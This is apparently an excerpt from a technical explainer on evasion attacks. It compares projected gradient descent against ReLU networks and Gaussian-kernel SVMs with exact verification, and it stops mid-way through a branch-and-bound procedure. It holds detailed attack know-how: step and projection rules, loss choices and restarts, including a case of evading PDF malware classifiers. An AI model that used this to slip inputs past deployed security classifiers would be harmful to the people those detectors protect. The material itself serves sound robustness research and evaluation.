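# Projected gradient descent attacks on neural networks and Gaussian-kernel SVMs, compared with exact search

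## Evasion attacks, the two classifiers, and what a failed attack proves

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image or a list of measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier mislabels it. The attacker does not alter the training data or the model, unlike in poisoning, where the attacker tampers with what the model learns from. The changed input is an adversarial example if it stays within an allowed distance of the original and the classifier mislabels it. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the change to an image is often so small that a person would still put it in its original class.

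Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look for adversarial examples. It changes the input in small steps that worsen the classifier's answer, and after each step it moves the input to the nearest allowed point. Because PGD is a local search that uses only the slope at the current point, it can miss an adversarial example that exists within the allowed distance. Exact search, or complete verification, either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists, given enough time. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of verification methods, that this problem is NP-complete for neural networks, which means roughly that every known exact method can become impractically slow as the network grows. PGD and exact search both assume full knowledge of the trained model, called "white-box" access.

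Research on evasion began with spam filters, where several groups showed in 2004 that small edits to a message could defeat a linear classifier. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2013) then used gradient descent to attack support vector machines (SVMs) and small neural networks that screened PDF files for malware. Its algorithm already moved the input back into the allowed region whenever a step took it outside. In the same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported barely visible adversarial examples for every sample tried on several image networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that moves every coordinate of the input by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the classifier's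 loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) used the many-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), from random starting points and argued that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has been the usual benchmark since.

### Two forms of the attacker's problem

Write x for the original input, y for its correct class, δ for the change and ε for the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The first form of the problem fixes the budget and looks for the worst damage:

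maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier's score function, L is a loss that grows as the answer gets worse, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Mądry and colleagues use this form. Biggio and colleagues use a similar one, in which the attacker minimizes the score of the "malicious" class within a maximum distance.

The second form fixes the damage and looks for the cheapest change:

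minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the classifier giving x + δ a class other than y

The solution to this problem is the minimum adversarial distance of x. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, and Szegedy and colleagues both state the problem this way. Because the constraint is awkward to handle, Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of squared distance and loss and searched over the weight, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains.

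An adversarial example exists within ε exactly when the minimum adversarial distance is at most ε. A method that solves the first form of the problem can therefore solve the second by bisection, shrinking the budget after a success and enlarging it after a failure. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) estimates distances this way, using an attack in place of a true solver.

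In the first form, the loss is only a stand-in for the error the attacker wants. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. At one point the model gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the label is right and the loss is 0.92. At another it gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. Even exact maximisation of the loss would select the first point and miss the adversarial example. This cannot happen with two classes. Li and colleagues therefore define verification through the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If the margin against every rival is positive everywhere within the budget, no adversarial example exists there.

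### Three ways to measure a change

The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) they come to

- L1: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7
- L2: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5
- L-infinity: 0.4

A budget of 0.45 therefore allows this change under L-infinity but not under L1 or L2. In two dimensions, the allowed region is a diamond for L1, a circle for L2 and a square for L-infinity.

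The three norms can differ greatly when the input has many coordinates. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L1 norm of 78.4. Changing one pixel from black to white gives 1 under all three. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore allows the first change and rules out the second, while an L1 budget of 1 does the opposite. A budget can't be interpreted without knowing the norm, and robustness under one norm is weak evidence of robustness under another.

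The appropriate norm depends on the application. In the PDF study, each feature was the number of times a keyword occurred, so the L1 norm counted the keywords an attacker had to insert. For images, L-infinity became the common choice because it limits how much any one pixel can change.

### The two classifiers

A small neural network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

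Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂. The operation max(0, ·), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), acts on each hidden unit separately, keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero. Deeper networks add more layers of the same form. The network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class.

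An SVM with a Gaussian kernel, also called a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, has the score

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

The sum runs over the training points xᵢ, whose labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. Each point contributes a bump of height αᵢ, upward or downward according to its label, and b is a constant. The distance inside the exponential is the L2 distance, whatever norm limits the attacker. The kernel precision γ sets how fast each bump falls off, so a large γ means narrow bumps. Training sets αᵢ to zero for most points. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) explains that only points on or inside the margin between the classes keep a positive αᵢ. These are the support vectors, although the chapter uses that name only for points exactly on the margin.

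Both scores make the attacker's problem non-convex, even though the budget region is convex under all three norms. In a convex problem, a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall, so a local search that reaches such a point can stop there.

A ReLU network is linear in patches, and its slope jumps wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. Consider a network with one input and three hidden units:

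f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 0.5) − 4 max(0, x − 1)

An attacker starts at x = 0.2, where the score is 0.8, and can move by up to 1.3 to find a negative score. A downhill search with small steps stops at x = 0.5, where the score is still 0.5 and rises on both sides. But every point from just above 1.33 up to the limit of 1.5 is an adversarial example.

Gradient descent against a Gaussian-kernel SVM can also fail by moving away from the decision boundary. An SVM trained on just two points, 0 with label +1 and 3 with label −1, with γ = 1, has both weights almost exactly equal to 1 and b = 0. Its decision boundary is at 1.5. Suppose the attack starts at −0.5, where the score is about 0.78. The bump centred at 0 dominates the slope there, so the attack moves left. The score falls towards zero but never becomes negative, although moving a little more than 2 to the right would have succeeded.

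A linear SVM has no such traps. Its score is w·x + b, so a change δ shifts the score by w·δ wherever the attack starts, and a formula gives the best δ. Under L-infinity, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. Under L2, the attacker moves in the direction −w, and under L1 uses the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight. With w = (2, −1) and a score of 0.6, the distance to the boundary is 0.6/3 = 0.2 under L-infinity, 0.6/√5 ≈ 0.27 under L2 and 0.6/2 = 0.3 under L1. The problem stays convex when each feature's range is limited. In Biggio and colleagues' experiments on the PDF files, the attack on the linear SVM kept inserting the highest-weighted keyword until that keyword reached its cap, then moved to the next.

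Logistic regression is linear in the same sense, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method is exact for it. On a model that distinguished 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with an L-infinity budget of 0.25, and no other attack within that budget could have lowered the scores further.

Gaussian-kernel SVMs belong on the hard side even though training one is a convex problem, because training adjusts the weights αᵢ while the attacker adjusts the input x. As Yadav and colleagues explain, kernel machines are linear in their weights but not in their input.

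### What success and failure prove

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can run the classifier on the changed input, confirm the wrong label and measure the distance from the original. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, so the failure proves nothing about the classifier.

An early example comes from the PDF experiments, where the neural networks looked much more robust than the SVMs under plain gradient descent. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the networks' score, where the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term to the attack that drew the search towards known legitimate files, it evaded the same networks much more easily within the same limits. It also worked markedly better against the same SVM with an RBF kernel (γ = 1).

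Running the same attack more times makes a miss less likely but does not rule it out. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods rarely find anything better on those networks, but they acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist.

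Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point within the budget. Some papers, such as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), call it adversarial accuracy. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the accuracy left after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier certifies an input when it proves that no adversarial example exists, so the share of certified inputs is a lower bound. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, the result is as ambiguous as a failed attack, because the input may be vulnerable or the proof method may be too crude.

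Suppose an attack with a fixed perturbation budget breaks 40 of 100 test inputs, including any that the classifier mislabels without any perturbation. A verifier proves 45 of the others safe and leaves 15 undecided. Robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 60%, and someone who ran only the attack would report 60%. Exact search, given time to finish, decides each of the 15. If it finds adversarial examples for 9 and proves the other 6 safe, robust accuracy is 51%, and the attack's figure was nine points too high. If it proves all 15 safe, the attack's figure was right, though the attack alone could not have shown it.

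The same reasoning applies to distances for each input, using the definitions in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). An adversarial example at distance 0.12 shows that the minimum adversarial distance is at most 0.12, and a proof that none exists within 0.05 shows that it is more than 0.05. In practice, the interval between the two bounds can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared PGD's distances with certified lower bounds on ten MNIST digits, and for networks with ordinary or adversarial training the lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller. The gap alone does not show whether PGD missed closer examples or the certificates were loose. Exact search closes the gap. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used it to construct adversarial examples, each with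 a proof that no closer one exists.

Combining or comparing upper bounds also requires care. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs, one attack breaks inputs 1 to 40 and another breaks inputs 21 to 58. Separately, they leave 60% and 62% unbroken, and the lower figure is a valid upper bound. Counting an input as broken when either attack breaks it is equally valid and gives 42%.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines with neural networks by dividing, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation found for one model by the smallest found for the other. Both numbers are upper bounds, so their ratio could be higher or lower than the ratio of the true minimums. It is informative only if the attack came about equally close to the true minimum on both kinds of model. They acknowledge that their main attacks were tuned on neural networks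 and may overstate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely because they expect kernel machines to have smooth loss surfaces, but an attack can still go in the wrong direction on a smooth surface, as it did with the two-point SVM above.

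## How projected gradient descent searches under each norm

In each step of PGD, the model determines the gradient, and the norm determines the step's direction and how the attack brings the input back within the budget.

### The algorithm

For an input x with correct class y, the attack runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting point, either x itself or x plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the loss at the current point.
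3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The model's weights stay as training left them.
4. Move a distance η, the step size, in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
5. Project. If the total change from x exceeds ε, replace it with the nearest change that does not. "Nearest" means ordinary Euclidean distance, whichever norm measures the budget.
6. Clip the result to valid inputs, for instance pixel values between 0 and 1.
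7. Save the point if the classifier mislabels it, or if its loss is the highest so far.
8. Go back to step 2 until a stopping rule applies.
9. Restart from another random point as often as time allows, and keep the best result.

In symbols, steps 3 to 6 are

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η s(gₖ))

where gₖ is the gradient at the current point, s turns it into a direction of length 1, and P returns the point to the allowed set.

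Projected gradient descent usually stops after a fixed number of steps. If the goal is only to measure robust accuracy, it can also stop at the first wrong label. Biggio and colleagues continued until a step barely changed the objective. Their attacker wants a malicious file to pass with as much confidence as possible, because a defender could catch a borderline file by moving the decision threshold slightly.

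Step 4 assumes that a feature can take any value in its range, which is false for keyword counts and other whole-number features. Biggio and colleagues describe one remedy, in which the attack tests the valid points around the current one and moves to whichever improves the objective most. This takes many more evaluations of the classifier.

### The gradient of each model

For the network with one hidden layer, write a = W₁x + b₁ for the inputs to the hidden units and z = W₂ max(0, a) + b₂ for the class scores. The chain rule gives

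∇ₓL = W₁ᵀ D W₂ᵀ (∂L/∂z)

Here D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Backpropagation evaluates this product from right to left, starting with the effect of each class score on the loss. It carries that back through W₂, zeroes the entries for units that are off, and carries the result back through W₁ to the input. Deeper networks repeat the zeroing and the pass back through the weights for every layer. In the one-input example with three hidden units, the slope of the score is −1 at x = 0.2, where one unit is on, −1 + 2 = 1 at x = 0.7, where two are on, and −1 + 2 − 4 = −3 at x = 1.2, where all three are on.

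For the Gaussian-kernel SVM, start with a single bump. The squared distance ‖x − xᵢ‖² has gradient 2(x − xᵢ), so the bump exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) has gradient −2γ(x − xᵢ) exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). Adding up the bumps with their weights gives

∇f(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ (x − xᵢ) exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The constant b does not affect the gradient. To make the SVM mislabel an input of class +1, the attacker lowers f by moving against the gradient, away from positive support vectors and towards negative ones. A support vector at distance r contributes to the gradient in proportion to r exp(−γr²), which peaks at r = 1/√(2γ) and then falls very fast. This is why the attack on the earlier two-point SVM went the wrong way from −0.5, where the bump at 0 contributes 0.78 to the slope and the bump at 3 contributes only −0.00003.

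With more than two classes, a kernel machine can have one weight per class for each training point. Each class score then has a gradient of the same form, and the loss combines the scores as it does for a network.

Each step against a Gaussian-kernel SVM with S support vectors and d input features takes about S × d multiplications to compute the distances and as many again for the weighted sum. For 1,000 support vectors and 784 pixels, that is about 0.8 million each. A network with one hidden layer of m units and K classes needs about m(d + K) multiplications for the forward pass and the same for the backward pass, which is also about 0.8 million each when m = 1,000 and K = 10. A support vector therefore adds about as much computation as a hidden unit, but the designer chooses the number of hidden units, whereas the number of support vectors usually grows with the training set. In the experiments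 of Yadav and colleagues, attacking a ten-class kernel machine at every budget took 15 to 20 minutes, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for a neural network.

### Steps and projections

A small step s from the current point changes the loss by about g·s, where g is the gradient at that point. The steepest step maximises g·s among all steps of length η, so it depends on the norm used to measure length. This is the linear problem from the previous section, where a formula gave the best attack on a linear SVM. At each iteration, PGD treats the model as linear and uses that formula to choose a step of length η.

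| Norm | Steepest step of length η | Step for g = (3, −2, 1) | Projection onto budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | η times the sign of each coordinate of g | η(1, −1, 1) | clip each coordinate of δ to between −ε and ε |
| L2 | η g/‖g‖₂ | η(0.80, −0.53, 0.27) | multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ |
| L1 | η in the one coordinate where g is largest in size | η(1, 0, 0) | soft-threshold δ |

Each of the three steps has the same length at every point, because it uses only the gradient's direction, not its size. A nearly flat region therefore does not slow the attack, but a gradient of exactly zero stops it.

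Suppose the total change after a step is δ = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1). Under L-infinity with a budget of 0.5, only the first coordinate is too large, and clipping it gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.1). Under L2 with the same budget, δ is too long, with a length of √0.90 ≈ 0.95. Multiplying it by 0.5/0.95 gives about (0.42, −0.26, 0.05) and keeps its direction.

The absolute values of δ add up to 1.4, which exceeds the L1 budget of 1. Soft-thresholding subtracts the same amount λ from every absolute value and replaces any negative result with zero. Dividing the excess of 0.4 equally among the three coordinates would subtract 0.13 from each, but the third has an absolute value of only 0.1. The third coordinate therefore becomes 0, and the absolute values of the other two must fall from a total of 1.3 to 1, so λ is 0.15. The result is (0.65, −0.35, 0). Rescaling, as under L2, would give (0.57, −0.36, 0.07), which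 also has an L1 norm of 1 but is farther from the original δ, at a Euclidean distance of 0.27 instead of 0.23.

Step 6 then clips to the valid range. Under L-infinity, the budget and the valid range each limit every coordinate to an interval, so clipping to the overlap gives the nearest allowed point. Under L2 and L1, projecting and then clipping always gives an allowed point, but not necessarily the nearest one.

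### The loss

Most PGD attacks maximise cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct class y, z_y is the score of that class, and the sum runs over the other classes. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Take class scores of 400, 100 and 50. The runner-up has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing every score by 100 leaves each decision as it was but lowers p_y to 0.93, and the gradient becomes usable.

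Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images. With the original scores, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant alone sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy.

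A margin loss avoids the saturation by working on the scores directly:

max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y

Croce and Hein call the margin loss the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It is positive exactly when some rival class outscores the correct one, so if an adversarial example exists, the point with the highest margin loss is one. Cross-entropy does not guarantee this. In the earlier three-class example, it ranked a correctly labelled point above a mislabelled one. The margin loss is −0.29 at the correctly labelled point and 0.20 at the mislabelled one, so it ranks the mislabelled point higher.

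The margin loss still scales with the scores, and an extreme rescaling could again push its gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 40, 10 and 5 and the first class correct, DLR is −30/35 ≈ −0.86, and multiplying all the scores by ten does not change it. An attacker can also run the attack once for each wrong class, targeting that class.

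The DLR loss needs at least three classes. With two classes and a single score f, the choice of loss hardly matters. Any smooth loss that rises as y f(x) falls has a gradient in the same direction, and the step discards the gradient's size, so the searches are identical except for rounding. For a two-class Gaussian-kernel SVM, the attacker can therefore minimize y f(x) directly.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

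A fixed step size η has to suit the budget ε. Under L-infinity, the allowed region is 2ε wide in each coordinate. Yadav and colleagues used 100 steps of ε/10, enough to cross it five times. The attack never reaches the far side if its steps are too short or too few, and it jumps over the good points if they are too long. With η = 2ε, every clipped step ends in a corner of the region, unless some coordinate of the gradient is zero.

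Line search is one alternative to a fixed step. It tests several step lengths along the chosen direction before moving. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML, attacks a Gaussian-kernel SVM with γ = 100 on two-feature data, under an L2 budget of 0.4. Standard PGD with a fixed step needed 39 gradient evaluations to change the SVM's label for the chosen point, while the version with line search needed 6.

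AutoPGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same 2020 paper, sets the step size from the progress of the attack, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with η = 2ε and adds momentum, taking 75% of the new step plus 25% of the previous move. At fixed checkpoints it reviews its progress. In a run of 100 steps, these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

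- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point so far. It explores the allowed region with large steps during the long first interval, then refines the best point in the later intervals. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary PGD.

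Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and all the attacks ran for the same number of steps. The table gives average robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

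| Loss | PGD | AutoPGD | Networks where AutoPGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin (CW) | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

On these networks, the loss mattered more than the step size. Replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss lowered average robust accuracy under PGD by more than four points, while automatic step control lowered it by one or two. The CW loss sometimes failed badly on individual networks, where it left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. AutoPGD did worse mainly on networks with gradient masking, where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. In a similar comparison under L2, the choice of loss made little difference.

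The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and at every size its loss levelled off below AutoPGD's. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, used it to score candidate networks during an automated design search because it takes little computation, and they acknowledge that it may overstate robustness.

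Random restarts help when the outcome depends on the starting point. In the two-point SVM, suppose the original input is at −0.5 and the attacker has a budget of 2.5, so it can reach any point between −3 and 2. A run with small steps succeeds if it starts to the right of 0, where the slope leads towards the boundary, and fails if it starts to the left. A uniformly random start succeeds 40% of the time, so the chance that ten runs all fail is only 0.6%. But if only 1 in 1,000 starting points leads to success, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is still 37%, and the attacker does not know this share in advance.

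The choice of implementation can also change the result. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for a related library, runs three implementations of PGD on the same CIFAR-10 network with the same budget, step size and number of steps. Two made the network misclassify all five test images, and the third succeeded on four. When the attack had to make the network classify the images as "dog", two implementations succeeded on all five and the third on only one. Five images are too few to rank the implementations, but the results show that the budget and step count do not fully specify an attack.

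### Why L1 is the hardest norm in practice

The steepest L1 step changes a single coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so an attack of 100 such steps can change at most 100 of them. Much of each step can also have no effect, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

The valid range matters most under L1 because L1 budgets are large. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives 0.5 as a standard budget for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity, and uses 12 for L1. An L1 budget of 12 would let a single pixel change by 12, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1, so most of the extreme points of the L1 region are not valid images.

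Croce and Hein derived the steepest step under both the L1 budget and the valid range of each coordinate. It takes the coordinates in order of gradient size and moves each in the direction of the gradient to the end of its valid range, until the budget is used up. For x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), a gradient of (3, −2, 1) and a budget of 1, the ordinary L1 step is (1, 0, 0). Clipping cuts this to (0.1, 0, 0), for an estimated gain in loss of 0.3. The correct step is (0.1, −0.5, 0.4), for an estimated gain of 1.7. A pixel with a random value can move half a unit on average in the direction of the gradient, so using up a budget of ε takes roughly 2ε pixels. Croce and Hein's exact formula gives slightly more than 2ε for realistic budgets, or more than 24 pixels when ε is 12.

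This result partly justifies a shortcut that attackers had already adopted for speed. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh's 2019 attack, SLIDE, picks a fixed number of coordinates with the largest gradients at each step and moves each by the same amount. Croce and Hein object to fixing the number, because the best number depends on the image and the gradient.

The projection can also waste part of the budget. SLIDE and another L1 version of PGD both projected onto the L1 budget first and clipped afterwards. With x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) again and an intended change of (0.8, −0.5, 0.1), the projection gives (0.65, −0.35, 0), as before. Clipping then cuts the first coordinate to 0.1 and leaves (0.1, −0.35, 0). This uses only 0.45 of a budget of 1, because the projection shrank the second and third coordinates to make room for a change in the first, most of which clipping then removed. The allowed change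 nearest to the intended one is (0.1, −0.5, 0.1), which uses 0.7.

The exact projection takes the room in each coordinate into account when it chooses the threshold. If rᵢ is the room in the direction of the change, the new change in coordinate i has size

max(0, min(|δᵢ| − λ, rᵢ))

with λ = 0 if the total is then within the budget, and otherwise with the λ that makes the total equal ε. Croce and Hein proved that projecting and then clipping never ends farther from x in the L1 norm than the exact projection does, and often ends nearer, which in effect hides part of the allowed set from the attack. The exact version takes time proportional to d log d, the same as plain L1 projection. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it improved almost every attack they tried, including SLIDE.

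Their own attack, L1-APGD, uses the exact projection and varies how many coordinates it changes per step. It begins with a fifth of all coordinates, which is 614 for CIFAR-10. With an initial step size of ε = 12, each moves by about 0.02. After every 4% of the steps, the attack counts how many coordinates differ from the original image in the best point so far, and divides by 1.5 to get the new number to change per step. If this number has almost stopped falling, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it resets the step size to ε and resumes from the best point. Near the end of a run, the steps changed on the order of 2ε coordinates on average, close to the theoretical figure, although the algorithm does not impose it.

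One variant starts with a budget larger than ε. It runs the first 30% of the steps at 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε, and the last 40% at ε, projecting onto the smaller region each time the budget shrinks. Croce and Hein reason that the points with the highest loss probably lie on the edges and corners of the allowed region, which take many steps to reach, and that these points are easier to approach when they lie inside a larger region.

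### From a fixed budget to a distance

Bisecting over the budget lets PGD estimate the minimum adversarial distance, and each round requires one complete attack. If the attack succeeds at a budget of 0.4, ten rounds narrow the search interval to a width of about 0.0004.

Only the upper end of that interval is a bound, since the lower end is just a budget at which the attack failed. Bisection also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget will succeed at every larger one. An adversarial example within one budget is also within every larger budget, but PGD follows a different path at each budget and can fail at 0.3 after succeeding at 0.25. The attacker should therefore keep the adversarial example with the smallest perturbation from any round and measure that perturbation directly, since it may be smaller than the budget that produced it.

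A minimum-norm attack adjusts the budget during a single run. Pintor, Roli and colleagues describe one such attack, FMN, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*.

1. Start at x with a budget of zero.
2. Until the attack finds an adversarial example, set the budget to the current size of the change plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. The estimate is the margin divided by the size of its gradient.
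3. Take a gradient step that reduces the margin, project onto the current budget and clip to valid inputs.
4. If the classifier now mislabels the point, save it if it is the closest so far, and shrink the budget by a small percentage.
5. If an earlier point was adversarial but the current one is not, enlarge the budget by a small percentage.
6. Repeat from step 3, or from step 2 if there has been no success yet, with smaller adjustments each time.

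The estimate in step 2 is exact for a linear classifier if the gradient is measured by its L1 norm for an L-infinity budget, its L2 norm for an L2 budget and its L-infinity norm for an L1 budget. For a curved boundary it is only a first guess, and later adjustments move the point back and forth across the boundary while the distance shrinks. FMN can also start from an input of another class, in which case it bisects the line between that input and x ten times to find a mislabelled point closer to x.

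FMN uses the same gradient step for every norm, scaled to unit L2 length, so the norm affects only the projection and the distance estimate. Under L1 it projects before clipping, an order that Croce and Hein found wasteful, yet its largest advantage over PGD came under L1. Pintor and colleagues gave both attacks 1,000 queries on each of 1,000 ImageNet images. With an L1 budget of 1, FMN succeeded on 38.4% of the images for one network and 39.8% for another, compared with 31.4% and 30.4% for PGD. The gap was four to five points under L2, and under L-infinity it was about four points on one network and zero on the other. A single run of FMN also gives a distance for each image, which is enough to compute accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget.

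The estimate can depend heavily on the attack. For an MNIST network trained to be verifiably robust under L-infinity, Pintor and colleagues report the median L1 distance found by each of three attacks, tuned for each image. FMN found a median of 1.96, and the other two found 5.44 and 109.4. Each figure is an upper bound, so the true median is at most 1.96. Under L2 on the same network, FMN's median was 0.94, worse than the 0.79 found by an older attack designed for L2. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps.

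## How exact search decides whether an adversarial example exists

A downhill search on the three-unit network from the first section stops at 0.5 and misses the adversarial examples beyond 1.33. The attacker can reach any point between −1.1 and 1.5. Exact search can't test these infinitely many points one at a time, so it works with whole regions. A ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions on which its score is linear, and a linear function is easy to minimise. A Gaussian-kernel SVM has no linear regions, so exact search has to use upper and lower bounds on its score.

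### A ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer program also requires some variables to be whole numbers, which is enough to describe a ReLU.

Let p be the input to a hidden unit and q = max(0, p) its output. Suppose that p stays between a negative number l and a positive number u for every input within the budget. The encoding in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* adds a variable z, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

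- q ≥ 0
- q ≥ p
- q ≤ uz
- q ≤ p − l(1 − z)

The variable z indicates whether the unit is on. If z = 0, the first and third inequalities force q to be 0, and the second then requires p ≤ 0. If z = 1, the second and fourth force q to equal p, and the first then requires p ≥ 0.

In the three-unit network, x lies between −1.1 and 1.5. The second hidden unit receives x − 0.5, which lies between −1.6 and 1, so its output q₂ satisfies q₂ ≥ 0, q₂ ≥ x − 0.5, q₂ ≤ z₂ and q₂ ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.6(1 − z₂). The other two units have similar inequalities, and the solver minimises the score 1 − q₁ + 2q₂ − 4q₃.

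Fixing every binary variable leaves an ordinary linear program. Three binary variables have eight combinations, but only four are possible here because the units switch on in order at 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Units that are on | Range of x | Score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.1 to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 0 to 0.5 | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| First and second | 0.5 to 1 | x | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 to 1.5 | 4 − 3x | −0.5 |

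The lowest score is −0.5, at x = 1.5, so an adversarial example exists. The same enumeration would work for any ReLU network, but n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states.

Many units need no binary variable because they are either always on (l ≥ 0) or always off (u ≤ 0) for inputs within the budget. These units are called stable, and the rest are called unstable. Convolutions, average pooling and residual connections are linear, and max pooling needs only a few more binary variables, so the encoding covers most image classifiers built from ReLUs.

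With more than two classes, the verifier must check whether any incorrect class can outscore the correct one. It can solve one problem per incorrect class or use extra binary variables to encode the highest score among the incorrect classes. Either way, it can first drop any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

The budget ε constrains the change δ. Under L-infinity, the constraints are −ε ≤ δⱼ ≤ ε for each coordinate j. Under L1, each coordinate gets an extra variable tⱼ with tⱼ ≥ δⱼ and tⱼ ≥ −δⱼ, and the tⱼ must sum to at most ε. Both sets of constraints are linear. The L2 constraint, Σδⱼ² ≤ ε², is quadratic, so fixing the binary variables leaves a problem that is convex but not linear. To find the minimum adversarial distance, the solver minimises the norm instead of bounding it, which under L2 moves the quadratic expression into the objective.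 None of the three norms needs additional binary variables.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound avoids checking most of the combinations. It calculates a lower bound on the score over a whole region and divides the region only if the bound does not determine whether the region contains an adversarial example.

To get the bound, the solver allows each z to take any value between 0 and 1. The output q can then lie anywhere between the ReLU's graph and the straight line that joins its values at l and u. This relaxed problem includes every solution of the original, so its minimum is never above the true one. It is also a linear program, at least under L-infinity and L1.

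1. Bound: solve the relaxed problem for the current region.
2. Prune: if the lower bound is positive, discard the region, because it contains no adversarial example.
3. Test: otherwise, run the network on the input at which the relaxed problem reached its minimum. If the network mislabels it, stop with an adversarial example.
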